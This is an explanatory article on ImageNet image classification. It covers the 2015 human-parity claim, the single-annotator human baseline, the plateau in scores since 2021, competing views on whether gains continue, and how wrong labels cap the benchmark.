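# Whether machine learning gains continue after human parity in image classification

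## ImageNet, the human baseline and how machines passed it

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows by choosing from a fixed list of categories. For most of the 2010s, computer vision researchers measured their progress at this task with a single test, ImageNet. In February 2015 a program from Microsoft made fewer errors on that test than the human whose score the organisers had published the year before. The best programs kept improving for several years, but their scores have barely moved since about 2021. Researchers disagree about whether scores have levelled off because machine learning has reached a limit, because programs are near human ability, or only because the test can no longer measure progress well. The answer depends largely on what the test counts and where the human score came from.

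### What the test counts

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted under some 22,000 headings from WordNet, a database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made part of this collection a benchmark. The organisers chose 1,000 categories and kept them fixed from 2012. They supplied 1,281,167 labelled images for training and 50,000 for validation, which means checking a model during development. For the final test, they withheld the labels of another 100,000 images, so teams had to submit their guesses to a server for scoring. The categories include cowboy boots, restaurants and 120 breeds of dog, because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones.

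The pictures came from Flickr and from image search engines, which the organisers queried in several languages. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform then voted on whether each picture matched its label. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, though later audits found many more problems.

Each image carries exactly one label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has no way of knowing which of the two the label names. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matches the label. In symbols, with *N* images, and with *d* equal to 0 when guess *j* on image *i* is right and 1 when it is wrong:

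error = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Top-1 error counts only a model's first guess, so it is much higher than top-5 error for the same model. The best single network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) had a top-5 error of 5.71% and a top-1 error of 21.59%. The two measures are easy to confuse because the contest ranked teams by top-5 error on the hidden test set, while papers since then mostly give top-1 accuracy (100% minus top-1 error) on the public validation images.

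### How a classifier learns

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Networks in the contest years typically took in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. A neural network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, usually one that turns negative values into zero. In a convolutional network, the type that dominated the contest from 2012, a layer slides the same small filters across the whole image. The filters in the first layer mostly end up responding to edges and textures, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category, and the categories with the five highest scores are the five guesses.

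Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The program takes a small batch of training images, compares the network's scores with the correct labels, and calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. It moves each weight slightly in that direction, then takes the next batch. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 128 images and went through the full training set about 80 times, or roughly 800,000 rounds of adjustment. To keep the network from memorising the images, they cropped each one at random, mirrored half of them and varied the colours. Training one large model took three to four weeks on four or eight graphics processors.

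Three things go into the result. Data supplies the examples. Compute, the amount of calculation, pays for bigger networks and longer training. Algorithm design covers the rest: the arrangement of the layers, the rule for adjusting weights, even the way of choosing the random starting values. He and colleagues give an unusually clean example of a gain from design alone. They took a 14-layer network and replaced the rule that zeroes negative values with one that scales them by a learned amount. Top-1 error fell from 33.82% to 32.64% on the same data, at almost no extra cost. They also worked out how large the random starting weights should be, and with that change a 30-layer network trained successfully where the older method had stalled completely. (The deeper network was still less accurate than the 14-layer one, a problem that the same team solved by the end of the year.)

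Model size and training data cannot simply substitute for each other. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes. The smallest networks gained nothing from more images because they had no capacity left to use them. A large network got stuck at 27% error with 30 million training images but reached 19% with a larger set, on a harder version of the test with only ten labelled ImageNet examples per category. These results do not measure how much each factor contributed to overall progress.

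### The contest from 2010 to 2017

A team led by NEC Labs won the first contest with a top-5 error of 28.2%. Its program used hand-designed features, which are fixed rules for summarising local patterns of light and dark, to describe each image, and then applied a standard statistical classifier. In 2011, Xerox reduced the error to 25.8% with a similar approach.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which still used designed features. A second entry, which the team had also trained on extra ImageNet pictures, had the 15.3% error that most accounts give for AlexNet. The vast majority of the 2013 entries were convolutional networks, including the winner (Clarifai, 11.7%), and in 2014 Google's GoogLeNet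 won with 6.66%. Results from the first three contests are only roughly comparable because the list of categories changed twice, but from 2012 onward every team faced the same images.

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft tested their system on the contest's server, though outside the contest itself. They combined the predictions of six networks and reached an error of 4.94%, just under the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had reported for a person. *Batch Normalization* (2015), published the same month, reported 4.82%, also from six networks. In December, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described ResNet, the design with which the Microsoft team had won that year's contest at 3.57%. ResNet made it practical to train networks of up to 152 layers. The two February papers had already beaten the human figure ten months earlier,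 although a recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), credits ResNet with doing so first. The last winner, SENet in 2017, had an error of 2.25%, and the organisers then retired the classification track.

The Microsoft researchers wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors "in cases that are trivial for humans". Their system made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. In the company's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel quotes Jian Sun, one of the four researchers, as saying that people easily tell a sheep from a cow, while computers sometimes get this wrong, but that computers are better at telling one breed of sheep from another.

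### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

The 5.1% human error rate comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford and a co-author of the study. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and let the user pick five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they did not know which categories existed, so the team relied on two annotators who had practised. Karpathy, the first, labelled 500 images as training and then 1,500 test images, at about one a minute, although some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes. He described the exercise in a blog post, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014), and has since recalled being "jokingly referred to as the reference human for ImageNet".

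The second annotator practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%, more than twice the first annotator's. Nearly half of the mistakes came from overlooking the correct category in the list.

GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8% on the 1,500 images, so the practised human was still ahead in 2014, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then sorted the mistakes, about 76 by the annotator and 102 by the network, by cause.

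| Cause of the mistake | Annotator | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar breeds or species apart | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Not knowing that the category was on the list | 18 (24%) | does not apply |
| Several objects in one picture | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Too few example pictures to learn the category | 4 (5%) | does not apply |
| Wrong label in the dataset | about 5 | about 5 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
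| Photo filter distorting colour or contrast | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow of the object | 0 | 6 (6%) |

The remainder are scattered or unassigned. Few of the human mistakes have to do with eyesight. About 50 of the 76 came from not knowing dog breeds, not knowing the list of categories, or having too few examples to go by, and Russakovsky and colleagues expected practice and expert annotators to remove many of these. The network's mistakes were more often failures to make out the object at all. Similar error totals can therefore reflect quite different abilities. A machine could make fewer errors than the annotator by being better at telling terrier breeds apart, while still missing the sunglasses on somebody's face.

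There is also the matter of chance. A score on 1,500 images is an estimate of what the annotator would have scored on all 100,000, and its standard error follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057

Karpathy's 5.1% error rate, measured on 1,500 photographs, has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The machine's 4.94% was measured on the full test set and is uncertain by less than 0.1 points. The two scores differ by 0.16 points, or two to three of Karpathy's 1,500 photographs, which is too little to tell whether the February 2015 system was better or worse than he was. ResNet's 3.57%, ten months later, is below the range, so by the end of the year the claim that machines had passed Karpathy was sound.

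Whether the models had passed people in general is harder to settle, because people's error rates vary by much more than the sampling error. The two annotators differed by seven percentage points. They also made mostly different mistakes. Both misclassified only five of the 204 images they had each labelled, and the researchers thought two of those five had wrong labels. If an image counts as correct when either person got it right, the pair's error is 2.4%, close to SENet's in 2017. That is a generous way of counting, and 204 images is a small sample, but it suggests that a few practised people working together would have matched the models for another two years. "Human parity" on ImageNet therefore means that a model scored at least as well as one diligent graduate student on one test.

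### How long the crossing took

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) treats human performance as a range rather than a point and estimates how quickly machines moved through it. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. For the bottom of the range, five untrained people (staff and a few friends) tried the task on Karpathy's interface. Their top-5 accuracies ran from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. For the top, the group used Karpathy's own score as a trained annotator. Machines took over 14 years to reach the untrained median, which AlexNet passed in 2012, and three more to reach Karpathy's score in 2015. Gains continued up to 2020, but more slowly.

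The three-year figure is the more solid of the two. The 14-year figure starts in 1998 with LeNet, an early convolutional network that could not have been tested on ImageNet then because the dataset did not appear until 2009. AI Impacts also acknowledges that its five people were not a random sample and had no time limit. Both figures depend on using the median of the five as the untrained human level. If that level is instead set by the best of the five, who had an error of 11%, the contest winners passed it only in 2014, and machines reached the trained annotator's level less than a year later. Either way, machines took far longer to reach the human range than to cross it.

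Nothing in the contest results suggests that progress stopped at human level. The winning error fell by about 40% a year between 2012 and 2015 and by about 20% a year between 2015 and 2017, when it was less than half the human error. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is the labelled object, improved for even longer. It rose from 78.4% for the best single network of He and colleagues in February 2015 to more than 90% for the best models by 2021. Karpathy's exercise produced no top-1 figure, so it cannot be used to date when machines passed the annotator on this measure.

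### The scores since 2021

Most of the later gains came from training on images outside ImageNet. A network first learns from a very large general collection of images (pre-training), then trains briefly on the target task (fine-tuning). Zhai and colleagues pre-trained a network of nearly two billion weights on Google's private collection of almost three billion images, after removing 927,000 near-duplicates of images in their evaluation datasets. The labels were noisy because a semi-automatic process had assigned them. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy. Most of that accuracy came from pre-training, since the same network scored 84.86% with only ten labelled ImageNet examples per category, about one percent of the usual training set.

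*CoCa* (2022) reports results at three stages for a model that learned from images paired with text. The model scored 86.3% zero-shot, meaning without training on any examples from the task. It reached 90.6% with the pre-trained network frozen and only a final classifier trained on top, and 91.0% after the whole network was fine-tuned.

That was in May 2022, and the leaderboards have hardly changed since. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* preserves a leaderboard copy in which *CoCa* is just ahead of two entries from March 2022, which scored 90.98% and 90.94%. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, updated in May 2026, still ranks *CoCa* first. But both lists have gaps. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a new rule for adjusting weights that beat the previous best by 0.1 points when applied to an existing Google model called BASIC.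 *OmniVec* (2023), a network trained jointly on images, video, audio, text and 3D data, has a reported score of 92.4%.

The best published score as of late 2026 is therefore at least 92.4%, higher than the 91.0% shown on leaderboards. The higher figure calls for some caution because an ordinary network of similar size reached only 89.1% in the same paper's comparison, so the whole advantage would have to come from mixing kinds of data. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent in places. For example, the same result on another dataset is 63.5% in a table and 61.6% in the text.

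Results from 2026 fall below these records, partly because researchers now choose different conditions. *ViT-5* (2026) trains an updated network design from scratch on ImageNet alone. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) sets a record for linear probing, which puts a simple classifier on top of a frozen network.

| Year | Model | Training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | He and colleagues, best single network | ImageNet only | 78.4% |
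| 2021 | Zhai and colleagues | Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 90.45% |
| 2022 | *CoCa* | Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 91.0% |
| 2023 | BASIC with the new adjustment rule | Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 91.1% |
| 2023 | *OmniVec* | Pre-training on several kinds of data, then fine-tuning | 92.4% |
| 2026 | *ViT-5* | ImageNet only | 86.0% |
| 2026 | *Xray-Visual Models* | Pre-training, then a classifier on the frozen network | 89.3% |

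Accuracy is still rising in the "ImageNet only" rows, where *ViT-5* beat the previous best for a network of its family, 85.4%. It has risen very little among the fine-tuned models. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracks about fifty benchmarks each year. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), its associate director Vanessa Parli put the best ImageNet accuracy at 91% in 2021, with a gain of 0.1 points in 2022. The papers themselves date the 91.0% result to 2022, but they also show accuracy levelling off.

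A tenth of a percentage point on the validation set is 50 of its 50,000 photographs. The standard error of a 91% score on that many images is about 0.13 points, so a gain this small is hard to distinguish from chance, although comparing two models image by image can make the test somewhat more sensitive. A benchmark like this one, on which the best models can no longer be reliably told apart, is called saturated. Zhai and colleagues suspected in 2021 that ImageNet had reached this point, when their much larger network beat its predecessors by only a small margin on a relabelled version of the same images.

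The size of the plateau also depends on whether we measure accuracy or remaining errors. Accuracy rose from 90.45% in 2021 to 91.1% in 2023, a gain of less than one point that eliminated about 7% of the remaining errors. If the *OmniVec* figure holds, accuracy has risen two points since 2021, eliminating a fifth of the remaining errors.

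## Three views on whether gains continue

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual survey of the field, found that the best ImageNet score barely changed in 2022, but that by the end of that year the fastest systems could train an image classifier about 32 times faster than in 2018. How fast the field appears to be progressing therefore depends on whether one measures accuracy or training speed.

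### Four kinds of gain

In the narrowest sense, gains continue if models keep scoring higher on the same test. A model can also get better at harder images, such as objects seen from odd angles or in unlikely places, while its ImageNet score stays the same.

A third kind of gain is reaching the same accuracy for less money. Training speed is only a rough guide to this, because some of the 32-fold speed-up came from using more chips at once. That figure comes from MLPerf, a competition to train standard models as quickly as possible, and by late 2022 the winning systems used 1,859 chips on average. Stanford HAI estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 1.5 years, which would make training only about six times cheaper over four years. Better software may have cut the cost further.

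Finally, models can succeed at a wider range of visual tasks. In 2022 the best model correctly answered 84.3% of the questions in a test about the content of pictures, compared with about 80% for people. But according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the best model in early 2026 read only 50.6% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people.

### Why a percentage has to flatten

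Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a model that improves steadily gains fewer and fewer points. Suppose each round of research removes half of the remaining errors. Starting from 80%, accuracy rises to 90%, then 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 1.25, though every round was equally successful.

A chart of the logarithm of the error shows such progress as a straight line, because each halving moves the line down by the same distance. Another option is log-odds, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe as a natural scale for numbers between 0 and 1. For an accuracy *p*, it is

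ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75 and the step from 98% to 99% is 0.70, so the two are nearly equal again.

The ceiling on scores also distorts summaries across many tests. Stanford HAI calculated that the median benchmark in its 2023 report had improved by 4% in the latest year and by 42.4% since its launch, relative to the earlier score. Once models score 90% on a benchmark, their score can rise by at most another 11% on this measure, so some of the slowdown results from the ceiling.

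The ceiling does not explain all of ImageNet's plateau, however, because progress has slowed even when measured by the percentage fall in error, which allows for the ceiling. In the decade to 2022, the best top-1 accuracy rose from 63.3% to 91.0%. The error therefore fell from 36.7% to 9.0%, or by about 13% a year on average. At that pace, accuracy should have risen by about 1.2 points in 2022 instead of 0.1, and it would have reached about 95% by 2026. The best published score is 92.4%.

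This calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible. Suppose instead that 6 of every 100 photographs have labels that no sensible model would match. An improvement from 12% error to 9% would then halve the avoidable errors, although total error would fall by only a quarter. Researchers call the error that would remain with unlimited resources the error floor, and the error above it the reducible error. How we interpret the plateau depends heavily on where the floor lies and whether it comes from the labels or the models.

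Gains compound when they multiply instead of adding up. Above 90% accuracy, a chart of the score would hide such a pattern, but it could appear in three other places:

- **Log error:** the reducible error falls by a similar fraction each year.
- **Cost:** the price of reaching a given accuracy falls by a similar factor each year.
- **Time to close a gap:** models take less time to reach human level on each new test.

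### The flattening view

Some researchers hold that gains become too small or too expensive to matter once models are near human level. François Chollet, a Google researcher who wrote the widely used software library Keras, said in December 2017 that for vision and speech "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, opened his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* with that remark and argued that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He thought that neural networks mainly fill in the gaps between examples they have already seen. That works in "the very finite world of ImageNet", but no training set can cover everything outside it.

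Chollet's dating was too early for ImageNet. NASNet-A, a leading network of 2018, had about half of AlexNet's error, and by 2021 the best models had roughly halved the error again, though with far more training images. The growing resources needed for each improvement support this view better than any particular date does. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues estimated that halving the error takes more than 500 times the computation, and warned of "a future of much slower progress" unless researchers find more efficient methods. The same team had made the case more technically in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020).

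The results for 2022 were consistent with that warning. AI Index staff found minimal progress that year on most of the benchmarks they track. They left two well-known reading comprehension tests out of their report because nobody had set a new record on either. "There just isn't really any improvement to be made," Vanessa Parli told Stanford HAI. On ImageNet, the year's gain removed about 1% of the remaining errors.

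None of this explains why human level in particular should matter. In the cost estimate of Thompson and colleagues, improvements get more expensive both above and below a 5% error rate, with no change in the trend at that point. Human ability might matter for two other reasons. Once a program is as reliable as the person it replaces, a further point of accuracy may be worth little to the buyer, though that would not stop anyone from achieving it. Also, people write the labels, so where they can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, a model has nothing better to learn from. This would apply less to tasks where something other than human judgement settles the answer, such as a game or a mathematical proof.

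### The compounding view

The opposing view is that improvements in data, compute and algorithms keep multiplying, whatever happens to the score on one test. For example, effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute for image classification about every nine months, though the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 25 months. A nine-month doubling time is growth of about 2.5 times a year. If a laboratory also doubles its physical computation in that year, its effective compute grows about fivefold.

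Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for accuracy multiplies a compute term by a data term, both between 0 and 1. If each is 0.95, accuracy is about 90%. With the same data, unlimited compute would raise accuracy only to 95%. Accuracy can exceed that limit if both inputs improve. However, Erdil and Besiroglu were explaining past progress, and they caution that the formula may fail far outside the range of models they studied. Their work supports one part of the compounding view but does not predict that gains will continue.

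People who hold the flattening and compounding views can agree on how much compute further gains require. Suppose that halving the error takes about 500 times the effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the error halves every 2.7 years. If it grows only 2.5 times a year, as it would from better algorithms alone, a halving takes nearly seven years. Progress can stay steady despite steeply rising requirements as long as the inputs grow fast enough, so much of the disagreement is about how long that growth can last.

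Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make a different argument, about language models. They write that tests made of short tasks "may give an illusion of slowing progress", because small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. The length of task that it completes with success rate *s* is then

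*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that is 98% accurate per step can complete a task of about 34 steps half the time. At the same success rate, a model that is 99% accurate can complete 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete nearly 700. A small benchmark gain, from 98% to 99%, therefore doubles the length of the task the model can complete.

The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult and that a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested models by giving them a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their earlier ones. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have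 that problem. An ImageNet classifier only labels one picture at a time, so the argument matters for vision mainly when recognition is one step in a longer task, such as a robot clearing a table.

Supporters of the compounding view also argue that when models approach the top score on a benchmark, they have reached the limit of the test rather than of their own ability. Stanford HAI wrote in 2026 that "AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it". It pointed to a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions chosen to be hard for machines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so that harder tests can track progress after models approach the top score on easier ones. Estimated ability on that scale rises in a straight line over time. This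 is evidence against flattening, but whether it also shows compounding depends on how much more a model can do with each unit it gains on the scale.

### The measurement view

The third view is that the ImageNet score stopped tracking ability, so neither human parity nor the plateau means what it seems to mean. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues at Google Brain and DeepMind gave the best-known statement of this view in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), answering the title's question "Yes, and no."

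When a photograph shows several objects, such as a strawberry and an apple, a model can get better at guessing which one the label names by learning patterns in how people and search engines produced the labels. This raises its score without improving its vision. After collecting new labels, Beyer and colleagues concluded that part of the recent progress came from "exploiting biases present in the ImageNet labeling procedure".

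The same habits affect the comparison with people. A network could learn from its training images which of two objects the label usually names, while Karpathy had far fewer examples to go by. The network scored slightly higher, but some of its advantage may have come from having more labeled examples to learn from. The top-5 rule reduces this problem, since both could name several objects. The training and test images also came from the same sources, so the models were tested on pictures similar to those they had trained on. Thompson and colleagues cite work in which accuracy fell by more than 10% on new pictures gathered to resemble the originals.

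Flawed labels could also produce the plateau. Once a model gets nearly all the clear cases right, most of its remaining errors come from wrong labels and arbitrary labeling choices, so a better model scores only slightly higher. Beyer and colleagues still thought the progress was real. Human raters found fewer clear mistakes in the better models, and the team expected ImageNet to remain useful with its new labels.

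Later tests have similar faults. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% on nine widely used benchmarks, with the highest rate on a set of school arithmetic problems. It labels these figures "precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty items among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspicious, so the rate across a whole test is probably much lower. Parli concluded from the stalled scores of 2022 that the field needed more comprehensive tests. In its summary of that year's report, Stanford HAI (2023) listed ImageNet among the traditional benchmarks that no longer seemed sufficient.

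A stalled score does not by itself show whether the test or the models have reached a limit. Saturation usually means that the top models' scores are indistinguishable, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also requires those scores to be close to the highest the test allows. If they are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and better models may one day get clearly different scores again. Reaching human level does not make a benchmark saturated or stagnated, since models can surpass people and still differ clearly from each other. The paper reports saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks. It mentions ImageNet as a similar case but does not analyse it.

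Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap, and runs from 0 to 1. The five highest ImageNet scores, from 90.94% to 92.4%, give an index of about 0.73, which they would class as high saturation. But they calculate the index as if a large test were much smaller, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the study. With all 50,000 photographs counted, the gap is about eight standard errors and the index is practically zero. Nearly all of that gap comes from the doubtful *OmniVec* score, and the other four scores differ by less than one standard error. They also take the best score so far as the highest possible one, so the index cannot distinguish a test that leaves no room for improvement from models that have stopped improving. Telling the two apart requires better labels and different tests.

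### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on questions that researchers can test.

| Question | Flattening view | Compounding view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plateau remain after people correct the labels? | Yes, the best models stay close together | No, errors keep falling by a similar fraction | Much of the remaining error disappears, and rankings may change |
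| What happens to error as data, compute and models grow together? | It nears a floor, or the next gain costs too much | It keeps falling as long as all three grow | It nears a floor set largely by the labels |
| What happens to the cost of a given accuracy? | It falls too slowly to pay for the next gain | It falls by a similar factor each year | It may fall, but a cheaper score need not mean cheaper ability |
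| Do ImageNet gains carry over to unfamiliar images? | Yes, but they shrink there too | Yes, and the gap to people closes | Only partly, and models with equal ImageNet scores can differ widely |
| What happens on wider visual tasks and in other fields after parity? | Progress slows near human level | Models go well past people, and reach parity sooner on newer tests | Progress slows near the limit of each test, wherever people score |

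The three views are compatible. Wrong labels could explain most of the ImageNet plateau even as real improvements became more expensive, and falling training costs could offset that expense for years before they stopped falling. The clearest support for the flattening view would be a slowdown near human level on a test with accurate labels and a human score well below the maximum. If models kept improving quickly past the human score on such a test, the ImageNet plateau would be a poor guide to progress after parity.

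## Wrong and missing labels as a ceiling on the score

If faulty labels cause the ImageNet plateau, better labels should bring back the differences between models. Since 2020, several teams have relabelled some or all of the 50,000 validation images used for nearly all published top-1 scores. They found that many of the best models' apparent errors are faults in the labels. The number varies with who does the relabelling, and some of the remaining mistakes are ones few people would make.

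### How the labels went wrong

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces many of the dataset's faults to the question that paid workers answered. A worker saw a picture that had turned up under "quill", for example, and said whether it showed a quill, without seeing any other categories. Beyer and colleagues found that one such "quill" is a feather boa and one "passenger car" is a school bus, though ImageNet also has categories for feather boas and school buses.

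In some categories most of the labels are wrong. A wildlife expert who checked four categories from the weasel family confirmed the labels on 68% of the mink pictures, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and one of the 50 black-footed ferrets. Most of the other 49 show domestic ferrets. All the validation pictures labeled "canoe" show kayaks.

Other categories overlap, so they can't be reliably told apart by sight. ImageNet lists "laptop" and "notebook" separately, as well as "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures for that category show eyewear. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 validation pictures are pixel-for-pixel copies of training pictures, all with different labels. A large network they tested scored 42.5% on these pictures by the original labels, but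 93.4% when any correct answer counted.

The most common problem is that a picture shows several things. Its label is usually the search term used to find it, even if something else stands out more to a viewer. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture labelled "picket fence" in which a groom and a gown fill the foreground.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough count of wrong and missing labels. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that a person notices when first viewing a picture. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including 3.8% on pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures show more than one category, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier studies. The team had tried to label every visible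 object, but gave up because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked.

Russakovsky and colleagues found only five wrong labels in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%, but a quick check can easily miss a domestic ferret labeled as a black-footed one. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also points to a much higher rate. Experts found problems with 16% of the labels even on images that an error-finding program had not flagged, although more than half of those problems were a missing second label.

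If 12% of the labels are wrong, a model that only ever named things in the picture could not score above 88%. A model that also picked at random among the valid labels would do worse. By Volkov and colleagues' count, 28,685 images have one valid label that matches the original, and 15,279 have at least two, including the original. Such a model would therefore score at most

(28,685 + 15,279 / 2) / 50,000 ≈ 73%

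The best published scores, 91% to 92.4%, are above both limits. Either the models have learned to reproduce wrong and arbitrary labels, or some of the new labels are wrong, and there is evidence for both.

### Building a second set of labels

Beyer and colleagues produced the first relabelling of the whole validation set, which they called ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They built it in five steps:

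1. They ran 19 varied models on every image. The candidates for each image were its original label, each model's first guess and any other category that the models scored unusually highly, about 13 in all.
2. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 images as a reference. The team then looked for a smaller set of models that still proposed nearly all the right labels. Six models were enough to propose 97% of them, with only 7.4 candidates per image.
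3. Where the models all agreed with the original label, the team kept it without further checks. This left 24,889 images for people to judge.
4. Five crowd workers judged each image. They saw up to eight candidates at once and answered yes, no or maybe for each.
5. A statistical method combined the answers, giving less weight to workers it estimated to be less reliable. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote because it often drew on expert websites.

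The process yielded 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because all their candidate labels were rejected. Under ReaL accuracy, a model's first guess is correct if it matches any of the image's labels. In the third step, any mistake that the models shared with the original label went unchecked.

Beyer and colleagues scored the original labels against the crowd workers' judgments, as if the labels were a model's guesses, and the labels got 90.02%. Two networks available in 2020, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored about 90.5%, so they already matched the crowd workers' judgments slightly better than the labels researchers were using to grade them.

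Gains on the original labels also carried over to ReaL less well among stronger models. Each point gained on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models and 0.51 among the stronger half. This is partly because ReaL scores are higher and have less room to rise. The change is milder when measured by the percentage reduction in error. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error fell by 45% on the original labels and 54% on ReaL. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, it fell by 51% on the original labels and 45% on ReaL.

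The gap was much wider a year later. ViT-G, the network of nearly two billion weights that Zhai and colleagues trained in 2021, scored 90.45% on the original labels, while its predecessor ViT-H scored 88.55%. That lead of 1.9 points is about 950 photographs. On ReaL, ViT-G led by 0.09 points, or about 42 photographs, which is too few to show that either network is better. ViT-G may have mostly become better at guessing the original labels, or scores on ReaL may have reached a ceiling of their own.

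### Scoring well by learning the labellers' habits

When an image contains several objects, a network can raise its score by learning which one the label usually names. For example, a search for "desktop computer" tends to return different photographs from a search for "monitor", perhaps with the computer's case nearer the centre or a plain background. A network that learns these cues can guess the search term behind the label more often than by chance. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues likewise concluded in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that leading models exploit biases from the way ImageNet was built.

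Beyer and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how often a model would match the original label if it chose at random among the valid ones. For "desktop computer", random choice would match 29.9% of the time, but Noisy Student matched 71.1% and even VGG-16, a much older network, matched 60.0%. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, since a model could be good at identifying the main subject. But the label often names something other than the main subject, as with the picket fence.

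A stronger test compares networks trained to reproduce ImageNet's labels with models that learned from broader material. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, using new labels for 31,250 validation images from 625 categories. They left out most wild animals, which non-experts cannot label reliably. Trained annotators listed every ImageNet object they saw, using a model's top 20 guesses as a memory aid. They gave several labels to 37.9% of the images and none to 4.3%.

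The team tested five multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. GPT-4o, for example, received all 1,000 category names and had to choose one. About 5% of its answers were not on the list, so the researchers converted them to the listed name with the closest meaning. The last column of the table covers the 1,894 images where the annotators gave a single label that differed from the original.

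| Model | Kind | Original labels | New labels | Images with one, different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 88.2% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 85.3% | 86.5% | 28.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Matches images to text | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
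| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
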